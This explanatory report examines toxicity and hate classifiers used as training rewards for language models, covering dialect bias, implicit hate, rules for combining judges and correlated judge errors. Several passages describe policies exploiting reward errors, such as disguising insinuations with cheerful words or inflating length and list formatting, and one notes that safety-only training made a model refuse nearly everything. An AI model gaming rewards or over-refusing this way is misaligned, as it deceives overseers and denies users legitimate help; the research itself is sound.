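Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but after filtering it did worse on those about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African American English (AAE) than for tweets in white-aligned English, although the unfiltered model already predicted AAE tweets less well and AAE made up only 0.07% of C4.

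A small experiment with tweets as prompts shows how the dialect bias in labels, described earlier, also distorts the grading.

| | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability by Perspective, unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability by Perspective, filtered at 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human toxicity rating, unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human toxicity rating, filtered at 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

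Perspective's scores show a clear gap between the dialects both before and after filtering, but the human ratings show none. With only 100 samples per cell, a small real difference might not show up in the human ratings. The two measures also differ, since Perspective's figure counts only the worst of 25 attempts.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports similar harm from several detoxification techniques. All of them made models worse at predicting toxic tweets, as intended, but also somewhat worse at predicting harmless tweets in white-aligned English. Welbl and colleagues, who compare the two sets of results, say the loss on harmless tweets is again larger for African American English (AAE). Part of the general loss probably occurs because the models were detoxified using online comments but tested on tweets.

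A language model can become seriously biased with only a small change in its loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token can rise by at most −log(ε)/*n* for a text of *n* tokens. A filter that rejected nine out of ten texts mentioning Muslims would raise the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.023, about 1% of a typical value, yet users would hardly ever see the model mention Muslims. Counting what a detoxified model writes about each group is a better test for this bias.

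These experiments used filtering and steering on models that are small and old by today's standards, and reinforcement learning could cause more or less harm. But the classifier would still flag the same harmless text, and a reward of 1 − *p* would directly penalise the model for writing it.

### Implicit hate after detoxification

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, the 2026 replication study, asks whether detoxification also removes implicit hate. It tests DExperts, a steering method that combines the model with two others. One, the expert, learned from non-toxic comments in Jigsaw's data, and the other, the anti-expert, from toxic ones. The probability of each next word is proportional to

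P(base) × (P(expert) / P(anti-expert))^α.

The study set α to 1.5, so a word that is twice as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert is boosted by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The study applied this method to the smallest GPT-2 and counted a continuation as safe if its Perspective toxicity score was below 0.5.

| Model | Prompts | New tokens | Safe | Time per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
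| GPT-2 | RealToxicityPrompts | 20 | 95.8% | 0.2 s |
| GPT-2 with DExperts | RealToxicityPrompts | 20 | 100% | 2.0 s |
| GPT-2 | ToxiGen | – | Not reported | – |
| GPT-2 with DExperts | ToxiGen | 30 | 98.5% | 3.2 s |

The researchers conclude that DExperts is brittle against implicit hate, and suggest that the anti-expert saw too little of it in Jigsaw's mostly open abuse. This explanation is plausible, but the results can't confirm it because they include no figure for plain GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts. DExperts may have done badly on those prompts, or it may have reduced a much higher toxicity rate to 1.5%. The ToxiGen continuations were also one and a half times as long, which gave each one more chances to turn toxic. The study attributes the extra time to the difficulty of the prompts, but length probably explains most of it.

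The true rate of implicit hate could also be well above 1.5%. If Perspective missed three-quarters of the hate, as it did on ToxiGen in the 2024 audit, and raised no false alarms, about 6% of the continuations would be hateful. The study recommends adding other classifiers and human raters.

A steering method can instead get its signal from implicit hate. For *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite statements from ToxiGen and Latent Hatred, which include hate without slurs, as matching toxic and non-toxic versions. They recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two versions, then shifted it towards the non-toxic side as the model wrote. The reported gain is modest, with reductions in toxicity up to 5.34% greater than with other methods.

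A classifier that can't detect implicit hate gives a language model no reward for avoiding it. If an insinuation and a harmless reply both score 0.05, they earn the same reward, and the formula for the best possible policy keeps the ratio between their probabilities the same as in the starting model. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are openly abusive, 2% are implicitly hateful and 88% are harmless. Training that removes all the open abuse and treats the rest alike raises the share of implicit hate from 2% to 2.2%, or 2 out of every 90 replies. Training against open abuse might still reduce implicit hate by changing how the model writes about the same groups, but the reward doesn't ensure this.

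False alarms can turn that indifference into a preference for implicit hate. Suppose a harmless reply that names a minority scores 0.30 for toxicity, and an insinuation that doesn't name the group scores 0.05. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the insinuation relative to the harmless reply to about 12 times what it was before training.

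## Why and how several classifiers are combined into one reward

A second classifier can penalise a comment that the first one misses. In the earlier example about immigrants moving to a town, a toxicity classifier gave the insinuation about the spoons 0.05 and the harmless reply about housing 0.10, so training favoured the insinuation. If a hate classifier gives the insinuation 0.80 and the harmless reply 0.05, and the reward is the average of 1 − *p* over both classifiers, the insinuation earns 0.575 and the harmless reply 0.925. At β = 0.1, the best possible policy then makes the harmless reply about 33 times as likely as the insinuation, if both started out equally likely. This only works if the second classifier gives the insinuation a high score, and it also depends on how the developer combines the scores.

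### Reasons to use more than one

No single score covers insults, attacks on groups and implied meaning. In the test by Gligorić and colleagues, Perspective's insult score missed most of the hate but rarely flagged replies opposing it. The identity attack score caught more of the hate but also flagged more of those replies. Developers often have several scores but use only one. For example, Troshin and colleagues trained their reward model on seven Jigsaw labels, including insult, threat and identity attack, but steered the language model with only the general toxicity output.

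Classifiers with the same purpose also make mistakes on different texts. In the 2024 audit, Google's classifier flagged far more of the harmless statements in ToxiGen than OpenAI's did, so OpenAI's must have passed most of the statements that Google's wrongly flagged.

A policy trained against several classifiers has to score well on all of them with the same reply, so it has fewer ways to earn a high reward by exploiting one classifier's errors. For example, adding pleasant words to a toxic reply might lower one toxicity score without affecting another. Including a model that scores helpfulness also discourages the policy from avoiding toxicity by refusing every request.

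Finally, combining classifiers makes the reward depend less on any one provider. If four classifiers have equal weight, an update that shifts one score by 0.2 shifts the reward by only 0.05. Someone still has to notice the update. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) rescored 4,324 test items for 14 cents when Jev, a commercial safety judge, changed version. The old and new verdicts agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. Lee, Moon and colleagues also recommend repeating the training tests with the new version, because rescoring a fixed set of texts can't show what a policy will learn to exploit.

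### Averaging errors and choosing values

Averaging several measures of the same thing reduces random error. Suppose five classifiers estimate how hateful a text is under one definition, and each has independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The errors partly cancel, so the average of the five estimates has an error with a standard deviation of 0.2/√5, or about 0.09. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all five classifiers share.

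Combining classifiers that measure different things requires a value judgment about how much each thing matters. A toxicity classifier might give the reply "Anyone who calls immigrants thieves is telling a stupid lie" a score of 0.60, and a hate classifier might give it 0.05. Both scores can be right, because the reply is rude and opposes hate. Averaging them to 0.325 treats rudeness and hate as equally important, but doesn't produce a better estimate of anything. More data can't show whether the two should count equally.

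In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) found that learning the weights from people's preferences doesn't remove the need to choose them. He trained separate models for 12 principles, including toxicity, bias and factuality, using GPT-3.5's judgements of which of two replies was better on each. He then fitted weights to a dataset of human preferences. The sycophancy model, which rewarded replies for avoiding flattery, got a negative weight because people had tended to prefer the more flattering reply, so a developer who wants less flattery has to override that weight.

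### Putting the scores on one scale

Before adding scores, a developer has to make them comparable. Take four texts with these invented scores:

| Text | Surface toxicity | Hate | Rewards (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.05 and 0.40 |
| Coded hate | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 and 0.20 |
| Reclaimed slur, used harmlessly | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.80 |
| Harmless text | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.97 and 0.95 |

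The two rewards add up to 1.15 for coded hate and 0.90 for the reclaimed slur. If the hate classifier returned a logit for "not hate" instead of a probability, its rewards would run from −1.39 for coded hate to 2.94 for the harmless text, and the totals would become −0.44 for coded hate and 1.49 for the slur. The order reverses because the change of unit gives the hate classifier far more weight. *CorrGRPO* (2026) describes a related problem in GRPO, where the reward with the largest numerical scale can dominate the step that normalises the total.

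Two scores between 0 and 1 can still mean different things, as with the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, which have different thresholds. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, convert each judge's score *s* to

(*s* − μ) / τ,

where μ is that judge's offset and τ its spread, both measured on texts kept out of training and evaluation. This assumes that equal steps in a score mean equal steps in quality. They warn that converting scores to ranks isn't enough to justify adding them, since a rank shows which text is worse but not by how much. When the steps are uneven, they suggest isotonic calibration, which uses labelled texts to fit a step-shaped curve that never falls. The curve might show, for example, that 30% of texts scoring around 0.7 are harmful, and 0.7 then becomes 0.3.

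GRPO complicates combining rewards because it standardises their total within each group of replies. Suppose a group has two replies and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one reply fails both tests, the other gets the same advantage whether it passes one or both. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, standardise each reward separately within the group and then add the results, so passing both tests gives twice the advantage of passing one. Their method beat GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, but they didn't test it on toxicity.

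Standardising the rewards separately also changes their weights. If the four texts in the table formed one group, the reclaimed slur would score −0.24 and coded hate −0.31, because the hate rewards vary less and standardising stretches them more. This can also turn noise into a training signal. If a classifier scores every reply in a group between 0.03 and 0.05, standardising makes these differences as large as those between abuse and politeness.

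### The combination rules

| Rule | Combined reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average of the rewards | A high reward can hide a low one |
| Weighted sum | *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … | Someone has to choose the weights |
| Median | The middle reward | It ignores a lone classifier that is right |
| Minimum | The lowest reward | It keeps every classifier's false alarms |
| Mean minus disagreement | Mean − λ × standard deviation (or variance) | It penalises texts on which classifiers differ for good reasons |
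| Cap | One reward, as high as possible while another score stays under a limit | The limited score has to match real rates |
| Referral | The first judge's reward, or a stronger judge's if the first is unsure | Confident mistakes go unchecked |

The table below shows how three of them treat the four texts. In the last column, the surface classifier has a weight of 0.2 and the hate classifier has a weight of 0.8.

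| Text | Mean | Minimum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Coded hate | 0.575 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Reclaimed slur | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Harmless text | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean and the minimum both rank coded hate above the reclaimed slur, even though the hate classifier judged both texts correctly. The higher of coded hate's two rewards is 0.95, against 0.80 for the reclaimed slur, and the lower is 0.20, against 0.10. Coded hate therefore ranks higher under any rule that treats the two classifiers alike and never lowers the combined reward when one reward rises.

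Penalising disagreement doesn't help here either. With two classifiers, the standard deviation is half the gap between their rewards, so the mean minus one standard deviation is the minimum of the two. With a penalty on the variance instead, the slur ranks above coded hate only once the penalty's weight λ reaches about 6.9, and by then the open insult ranks above both.

To get the right order, the developer has to weight the classifiers differently. The reclaimed slur ranks higher once the hate classifier has more than about 59% of the weight. But a high weight also makes the reward more lenient towards insults that don't target a group, and the open insult in the last column scores almost as well as coded hate. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

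A developer with some trusted labels can fit the weights instead of guessing them. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) generated candidate answers to a small set of questions, scored them with a trusted measure, and adjusted the weights until the combined score favoured the best candidates. The paper tested this method on visual questions and mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. Labelling hate speech involves more judgement, so the fitted weights would reproduce the values of whoever supplied the labels.

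A third classifier makes the median useful. Suppose it detects implied meaning and scores the coded hate at 0.70 and the reclaimed slur at 0.15. The median rewards are then 0.30 and 0.80, because the other two classifiers disagree with the surface classifier on both texts. But if only one of the three had scored the coded hate as toxic, the median would have discarded that correct score.

### Strength on one score, weakness on another

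Adding rewards lets a reply make up for hate by being very polite or very helpful. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) give an example with logits in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. One reply has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has 45% on the first and 99% on the second. Each reply's two logits add up to the same total, so training favours neither reply.

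To fix this, the team adds the logarithms of the probabilities. If the two judgements are independent for a given reply, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the reply is good by both. This probability is 0.81 for the first reply and 0.45 for the second, so training multiplies the likelihood of the first relative to the second by 1.8. "Good" means better than a reference reply, which for harmlessness was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

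The logarithm also flattens near the top, so unlike a logit it adds little reward for further changes to text that is already harmless. Raising a reply's score from 99% to 99.9% makes the policy only 1% more likely to produce it. In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, training on the transformed sum produced replies that an outside evaluator more often judged both helpful and harmless, at every strength of KL penalty.

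The minimum goes further and uses only the worst score. It works like a filter that flags a text when either classifier does. If each classifier flags 5% of harmless texts and their false alarms are independent, the filter flags 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of harmless texts. If each also catches 80% of the hate independently, together they catch 96%. On the invented site with 700 hateful posts in 100,000, the filter catches 672 hateful posts instead of 560, but false alarms rise from 4,965 to about 9,680. Requiring both classifiers to agree would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25%, but would catch only 64% of the hate.

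### Ensembles that measure one thing

The best-known evidence for cautious rules comes from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Like Gao and colleagues, they trained a policy against small proxy reward models and measured the result with a larger gold one. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the proxies in the main experiments 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, differing only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

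"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compares single proxy reward models with three ways of combining several: the mean of their scores, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. With best-of-*n* sampling, all three improved the final score from the gold reward model by up to about 30% over the average single proxy when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

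In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with β at 0.01. A single proxy needed a β of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold score. The variance among the proxies' scores helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Under the mean, the policy was evidently moving towards replies that some proxies scored too highly. Adding a fourth proxy helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

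These results support averaging scores or combining them conservatively when several models measure the same thing and their errors are partly random. They don't show that the minimum of an insult score and a hate score makes a good reward. The proxy models were trained to judge general instruction-following, not toxicity. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) also reports that policies still exploit errors that all members of an ensemble share.

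Williams compared seven rules for combining scores, including the mean, median and minimum. All of them beat a single preference model, but he could not distinguish the differences between them from noise. His models measured different principles, and he tested the rules only on a small GPT-2 policy with GPT-4 as the judge. The choice of rule probably matters more under the heavy optimisation and noisy labels that Coste and colleagues used.

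### Setting a limit on harm

A developer can also leave harm out of the sum and set a limit on it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarises the method, it maximises average helpfulness while keeping the average harm score at or below a limit *d*. During training, the policy receives

helpfulness − λ × (harm − *d*).

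The developer chooses an acceptable limit for average harm, and the weight λ is adjusted during training. This multiplier rises while average harm is above the limit and falls when it is below.

This requires scores that are right on average, which a classifier may not produce even if it ranks texts well. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained a small model that answers questions about images, with limits of 10% each on harmful help and refusals of legitimate requests. After every step, each multiplier changed by 0.5 × (average score − limit). The scorer's average probability of refusal was 0.18 when only 2% of the labelled replies were refusals. At that average, the refusal multiplier would rise by about 0.04 a step, or 3.2 over the 80 training steps. In one run it reached 2.8 and pushed the model to refuse less, although the model was already well within the limit.

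Han corrected the scores with isotonic calibration, and about 200 labelled replies per question were enough to do this. Without limits, 8.9% of answers to 1,037 adversarial prompts were harmful. Uncalibrated limits reduced this to 7.6%, and calibrated limits reduced it to 4.8%. Han kept the raw scores for comparing replies to the same prompt, because the flat steps in the calibration curve would have given different replies the same reward.

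GRPO can also cancel the effect of the multiplier λ. On a harmful prompt, the reward before calibration is 1 − (1 + λ)*p*. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the factor 1 + λ, so the advantages stay the same however high λ rises. Standardising each reward before applying the weights solves this, as does leaving out the division.

A limit on the average also has a weakness for hate speech, because a model could keep hateful replies below 1% overall and still produce most of them in answers about one small group. Separate limits for each group would prevent this, but the developer would need enough labelled replies about each group.

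### Gates and fixed penalties

A gate makes one reward conditional on another. Liu and colleagues recommend this when one goal is much easier than the other, because a model may keep improving on the easy goal even if the harder one has a larger weight. Open abuse is probably easier to remove than implicit hate. A developer could therefore add the surface-toxicity reward to the hate reward only when the hate reward is at least 0.75. Coded hate would then score 0.20, the open insult 0.40, the reclaimed slur 0.90 and the harmless text 1.92. This gives the intended order, but the hate classifier now also determines whether the surface-toxicity reward counts, so its mistakes do more harm.

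The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a reward that combines Qwen3Guard's labels with a separate model's score for how helpful a reply is. If Qwen3Guard labels the reply or the reasoning behind it unsafe, the reward can't exceed −10, and if it labels the reply a refusal, the reward can't exceed −5. Otherwise the reward is the helpfulness score. The table compares this reward with the simple safety reward described earlier, for a 4-billion-parameter model answering without written-out reasoning.

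| Training | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to a large Qwen model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Combined reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The model refused almost everything when it was trained on safety alone. With the combined reward, it became much safer while refusing less often than before training, so it must usually have found a harmless way to respond to the harmful prompts that made up most of the test. The size of the safety gain is less clear because the two judges differ by almost 12 percentage points. The same guard model supplies the safety and refusal labels, so the combined reward draws on two independent models rather than three.

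Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, rely mainly on rules. Their model looks at an image and a request, tags each of them and their combination as safe or unsafe, and then answers or refuses. The reward is

format × (0.5 × tags + 0.5 × behaviour),

where format is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The behaviour part is 1 only if the model tags the combination correctly and then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. On one test of attacks hidden in images, the smaller model's safety score rose from 88.1 to 99.6, while its refusals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 27.0% to 24.3%. The program recognises refusals by words such as "sorry" and "cannot", which makes the reward easy to inspect but brings back a familiar problem. "I'm sorry people said that to you" could count as a refusal.

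### Different rewards for different prompts

Lee and colleagues avoid some of the weighting by using different rewards for different prompts. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 − *p*, where *p* is Jev's probability that the reply helps cause harm. On other prompts, the reward is a helpfulness score (from 0 to 1) minus the probability that the reply is a refusal.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained twice with a helpfulness score in the reward and twice without it. Before training, the model complied with 28.7% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test. Without the helpfulness score, compliance fell to 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in the other, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 23% and 34% of the time. With the score, compliance fell to 1.7% and 3.3%, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 59% and 53% of the time. Adding the score helped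 Qwen2.5 7B less, and its answers remained worse than the original model's.

The team also compared probability rewards with yes-or-no rewards from the same judge. With yes-or-no rewards, all eight replies to a harmful prompt earned the same reward in 92% of groups, so GRPO got no training signal from those groups. With probabilities, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups. A developer who combines several classifiers has the same reason to combine their scores without first converting each one to a yes-or-no verdict.

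In another version, Lee and colleagues sent a reply to a general language model when confidence, defined as the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, was below 0.93. In their tests, this increased refusals without a clear gain in safety. Disagreement between classifiers could also trigger a referral. In the example of the four texts, the two classifiers' scores differ by 0.75 for the coded hate and 0.70 for the reclaimed slur, but by only 0.35 for the open insult and 0.02 for the harmless text. A rule that refers any text with a gap above 0.5 would send only the two difficult texts to the stronger model, but it would miss any text that both classifiers misjudge in the same way.

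## What combining cannot fix: errors that classifiers share

If five classifiers all give the comment about the spoons a toxicity score of 0.05, the mean, median and maximum are also 0.05, and no rule for combining the scores can flag the comment. Combining helps when classifiers make different mistakes, so its value depends on how often they go wrong on the same texts. Researchers have measured this overlap for several kinds of automated judge and found that it is large.

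### How correlation limits an average

In the earlier example, averaging five classifiers cut the error from 0.2 to about 0.09, but only because their errors were independent. Real classifiers' errors tend to be correlated, so when one scores a text too low, the others probably do too. The correlation (ρ) is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together exactly.

The variance of an error is the square of its standard deviation, written σ². To find the variance of an average of J errors, add the variance of each error and the covariance of each pair, then divide by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders, which average ρσ². The result is

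σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

As J grows, 1/J shrinks towards zero, but the other part approaches ρ. Afrin and Shihab restate this as an effective number of judges:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The effective number of classifiers is the number of independent classifiers whose average would be equally accurate. Five classifiers whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. Their average has an error of 0.15, instead of the 0.09 it would have if their errors were independent.

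| Classifiers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| No limit | No limit | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |

If the errors of different classifiers have correlation ρ, combining any number of them is equivalent to having at most 1/ρ independent classifiers, or two when ρ = 0.5. In their work on fitting weights, Wang and colleagues derive the same kind of ceiling for the accuracy of a pool of models.

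A developer who knows how the classifiers' errors correlate can do slightly better than equal weighting by giving near-duplicates less weight. For example, three classifiers might each have error variance σ², with two of them having errors correlated at 0.9 and the third's errors independent of both. The variance of the combined error is lowest, at 0.49σ², when the near-duplicates get about a quarter of the weight each and the third gets about half. With equal weights it is 0.53σ².

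### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

In a simple model, each classifier's error is the sum of a part that all the classifiers share and an independent part of its own. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ = 0.2 and a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, each part has a variance of 0.02. Averaging a hundred classifiers removes nearly all of the independent error, but the shared error remains, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The classifiers disagree only because of their independent errors, so their disagreement gives no information about the shared error.

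Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can never reveal it. In this invented example, three classifiers give the same scores to two comments:

| Comment | Scores | True value | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We had soup at our table." | 0.05, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.02, +0.03, −0.01 |
| The comment about the spoons | 0.05, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.80 | −0.75, −0.70, −0.74 |

In general, if the true value rises by some amount and every classifier's error falls by the same amount, the scores don't change. The mean, median and spread depend only on the scores, so they are the same for both comments. A reward that penalises disagreement would therefore treat the comment about the spoons as safe, and a rule that sends disputed texts to a stronger model would never send it. Disagreement can also be high when the average is good, because large errors specific to each classifier may cancel out.

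Some shared errors do no harm in training. If every classifier scores all the replies to one prompt 0.1 too low, the ranking of those replies stays the same, and so do their GRPO advantages. Shared errors do harm when they vary between replies to the same prompt, because the policy can then get a higher reward by writing replies whose toxicity all the classifiers underrate.

Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much a search can exploit such errors. If a program picks the best-scoring of K replies, its score exceeds the reply's true quality on average by at most

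√(2*v* log K),

where *v* is the variance of the combined error. This assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve and ignores any offset common to all the replies. With 16 replies and σ = 0.2, the limit is 0.47 for a single classifier, 0.36 for five at ρ = 0.5 and 0.21 for five independent ones.

Detecting a shared error requires an outside check, such as human labels or a judge with different weaknesses, but these checks have errors too. If a researcher measures each classifier's error by subtracting one outside judge's score from the classifier's score, any noise in the judge's score enters every measured error and looks exactly like an error the classifiers share. Using two outside judges solves this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the classifiers' errors. The researcher can then take the covariance between errors measured against one judge and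 errors measured against the other, which excludes the judges' noise.

Finding two such judges is hard. When Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families, the judges' rankings of answers correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems and at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Judging whether a reply is insinuating is much more like judging answers to open-ended prompts than checking arithmetic.

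They also tested five judges on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. For each of 120 test problems, a small model wrote 32 answers and the combined judges picked one. The plain mean picked a right answer for 10.0% of problems. Five other combining rules did so for 7.5% to 10.8%, and none differed clearly from the mean. Using all five judges instead of one raised the share of right answers by 2.8 percentage points on average. The test was weak because the model rarely produced a right answer to pick.

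### How many votes a panel of language models is worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as right.

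The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For nine models, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. To measure the effect of the correlation, Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same error rates as the real ones on easy, medium and hard items.

| | Real panel | Independent judges |
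|---|---|---|
| Majority vote right | 72.0% | About 94% |
| Items that all nine got wrong | 51 | Fewer than 1 |
| Wrong when unanimous | 9.1% | About 0.02% |

The best single model scored 71.8%, and adding eight more judges barely improved on that. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. However, a developer needs labelled data to know which model is best.

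Mixing models from different companies didn't help much. Models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with the best model from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the full panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.94.

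Ambiguous items explain only part of the overlap in errors. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had 2.67 effective votes. Ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, but this comparison favours people because their most common answer is treated as correct.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) includes a direct test of toxicity labelling on 1,000 comments from Civil Comments. The sample covers the whole range from comments that almost nobody called toxic to comments that almost everybody did, and each comment has at least 50 human votes. Thirty-two language models labelled every comment as toxic or not.

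When errors were measured against the human majority, the 32 models had about 1.7 effective votes. That implies an average correlation of about 0.58, which is higher than Kohli found. Adding more models with the same average correlation would barely raise the number of effective votes above 1.7. The sample deliberately includes many disputed comments, which probably raises the correlation, so the figure might differ on ordinary posts.

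Li and colleagues also compared the share of the 32 models that called each comment toxic with the share of people who did. The models' share was about as far from the human share as the average vote of 1.5 randomly chosen people would be. A team that wants soft labels, which record how people's opinions divide, would therefore learn more from two extra raters per comment than from these models.

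Careful selection helps somewhat. The most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so Li and colleagues took panels of the top five or seven and replaced at most two models in each. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy on their own. Across four datasets, the swaps raised a measure of how varied the errors are by 25% to 56%, and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Some of the accuracy gain may be luck, because the search chose the panels on the same texts it scored them on.

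Two other studies of harmful posts also found little benefit from extra judgements. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) covers posts about US elections and includes hate speech as a category. In that study, a majority vote of five models agreed slightly less with crowd workers. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) tests fast decision models, which return the probability of a label instead of text, as hate speech detectors. Supplying a definition or splitting the question into narrower ones did not reliably improve their classifications. Several answers from one model can easily contain the same error.

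### Reward models with different origins

Shared errors matter more when a panel serves as a reward than when it labels a fixed set of texts, because training then searches for texts that fool the panel. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google studied shared errors during such a search, including whether reward models make more varied mistakes if they differ from the start of their training.

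They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set their starting values and the sample of web text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were helpful conversation, summaries of Reddit posts, and summaries that stay factually consistent with a news article.

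The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. The largest ones ranked 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries correctly, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. The models differed more on text chosen to score well. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's top-scoring summaries.

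The team then combined reward models in groups of five, used each group to choose among sampled summaries, and used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the starting model's.

| Reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Varying the pretraining helped more than varying the fine-tuning. This fits the formula, because separately pretrained models should have less correlated errors. Most developers can't afford to pretrain five models, however, so they would have to choose existing ones that other companies built separately.

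Some faults remained however the models were combined. During reinforcement learning on helpfulness, the share of replies written as lists rose from roughly 8% in the human preference data to about 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When models were trained for factual consistency, their summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague sentence makes fewer claims that could be wrong. All five members of the ensemble rewarded these changes, even though they had been pretrained differently.

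Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves so far from the reward models' training data that the models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the preference data, for example, people slightly favoured longer summaries. Each reward model learned this preference, and training exaggerated it. Toxicity classifiers could all learn to associate cheerful words with low toxicity, and a policy could respond by using cheerful words to express insinuations. This is an inference, because the experiments did not involve toxicity.

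The larger reward model used as an evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones. When the team instead used a general language model that was not trained on that data, they found more cases where further training made the output worse. A reference classifier can likewise miss over-optimisation if it was trained on the same comments as the classifiers in the reward.

### A safety judge tested as a reward

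Lee and colleagues tested for such overlap in November 2026 with judges that score harmful replies. They studied harmful replies in general, such as instructions for crime, and did not measure implicit hate separately. The question they put to Jev, the commercial judge they used as a reward, does list hateful content as one example of harm.

They propose checking a judge in four steps:

- Before training, fix the wording of the question and a confidence threshold.
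- Test the judge on responses that people have labelled, and compare its misses with those of other judges.
- During training, have two reference judges track harm that the judge passes.
- Near the end, have people read a sample of what it passed.

A new version of the same judge needs the labelled test and the training test again, and a different judge needs the whole procedure. The team set only the threshold rule in advance and drew the other criteria from the results, so the procedure still needs testing on new judges.

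The team used 100 labelled responses to set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest confidence at which at least 95% of Jev's verdicts were right. Jev therefore confidently passes a response if it puts the probability of harm at about 0.07 or lower. The team called a harmful response that passes this way a confident miss.

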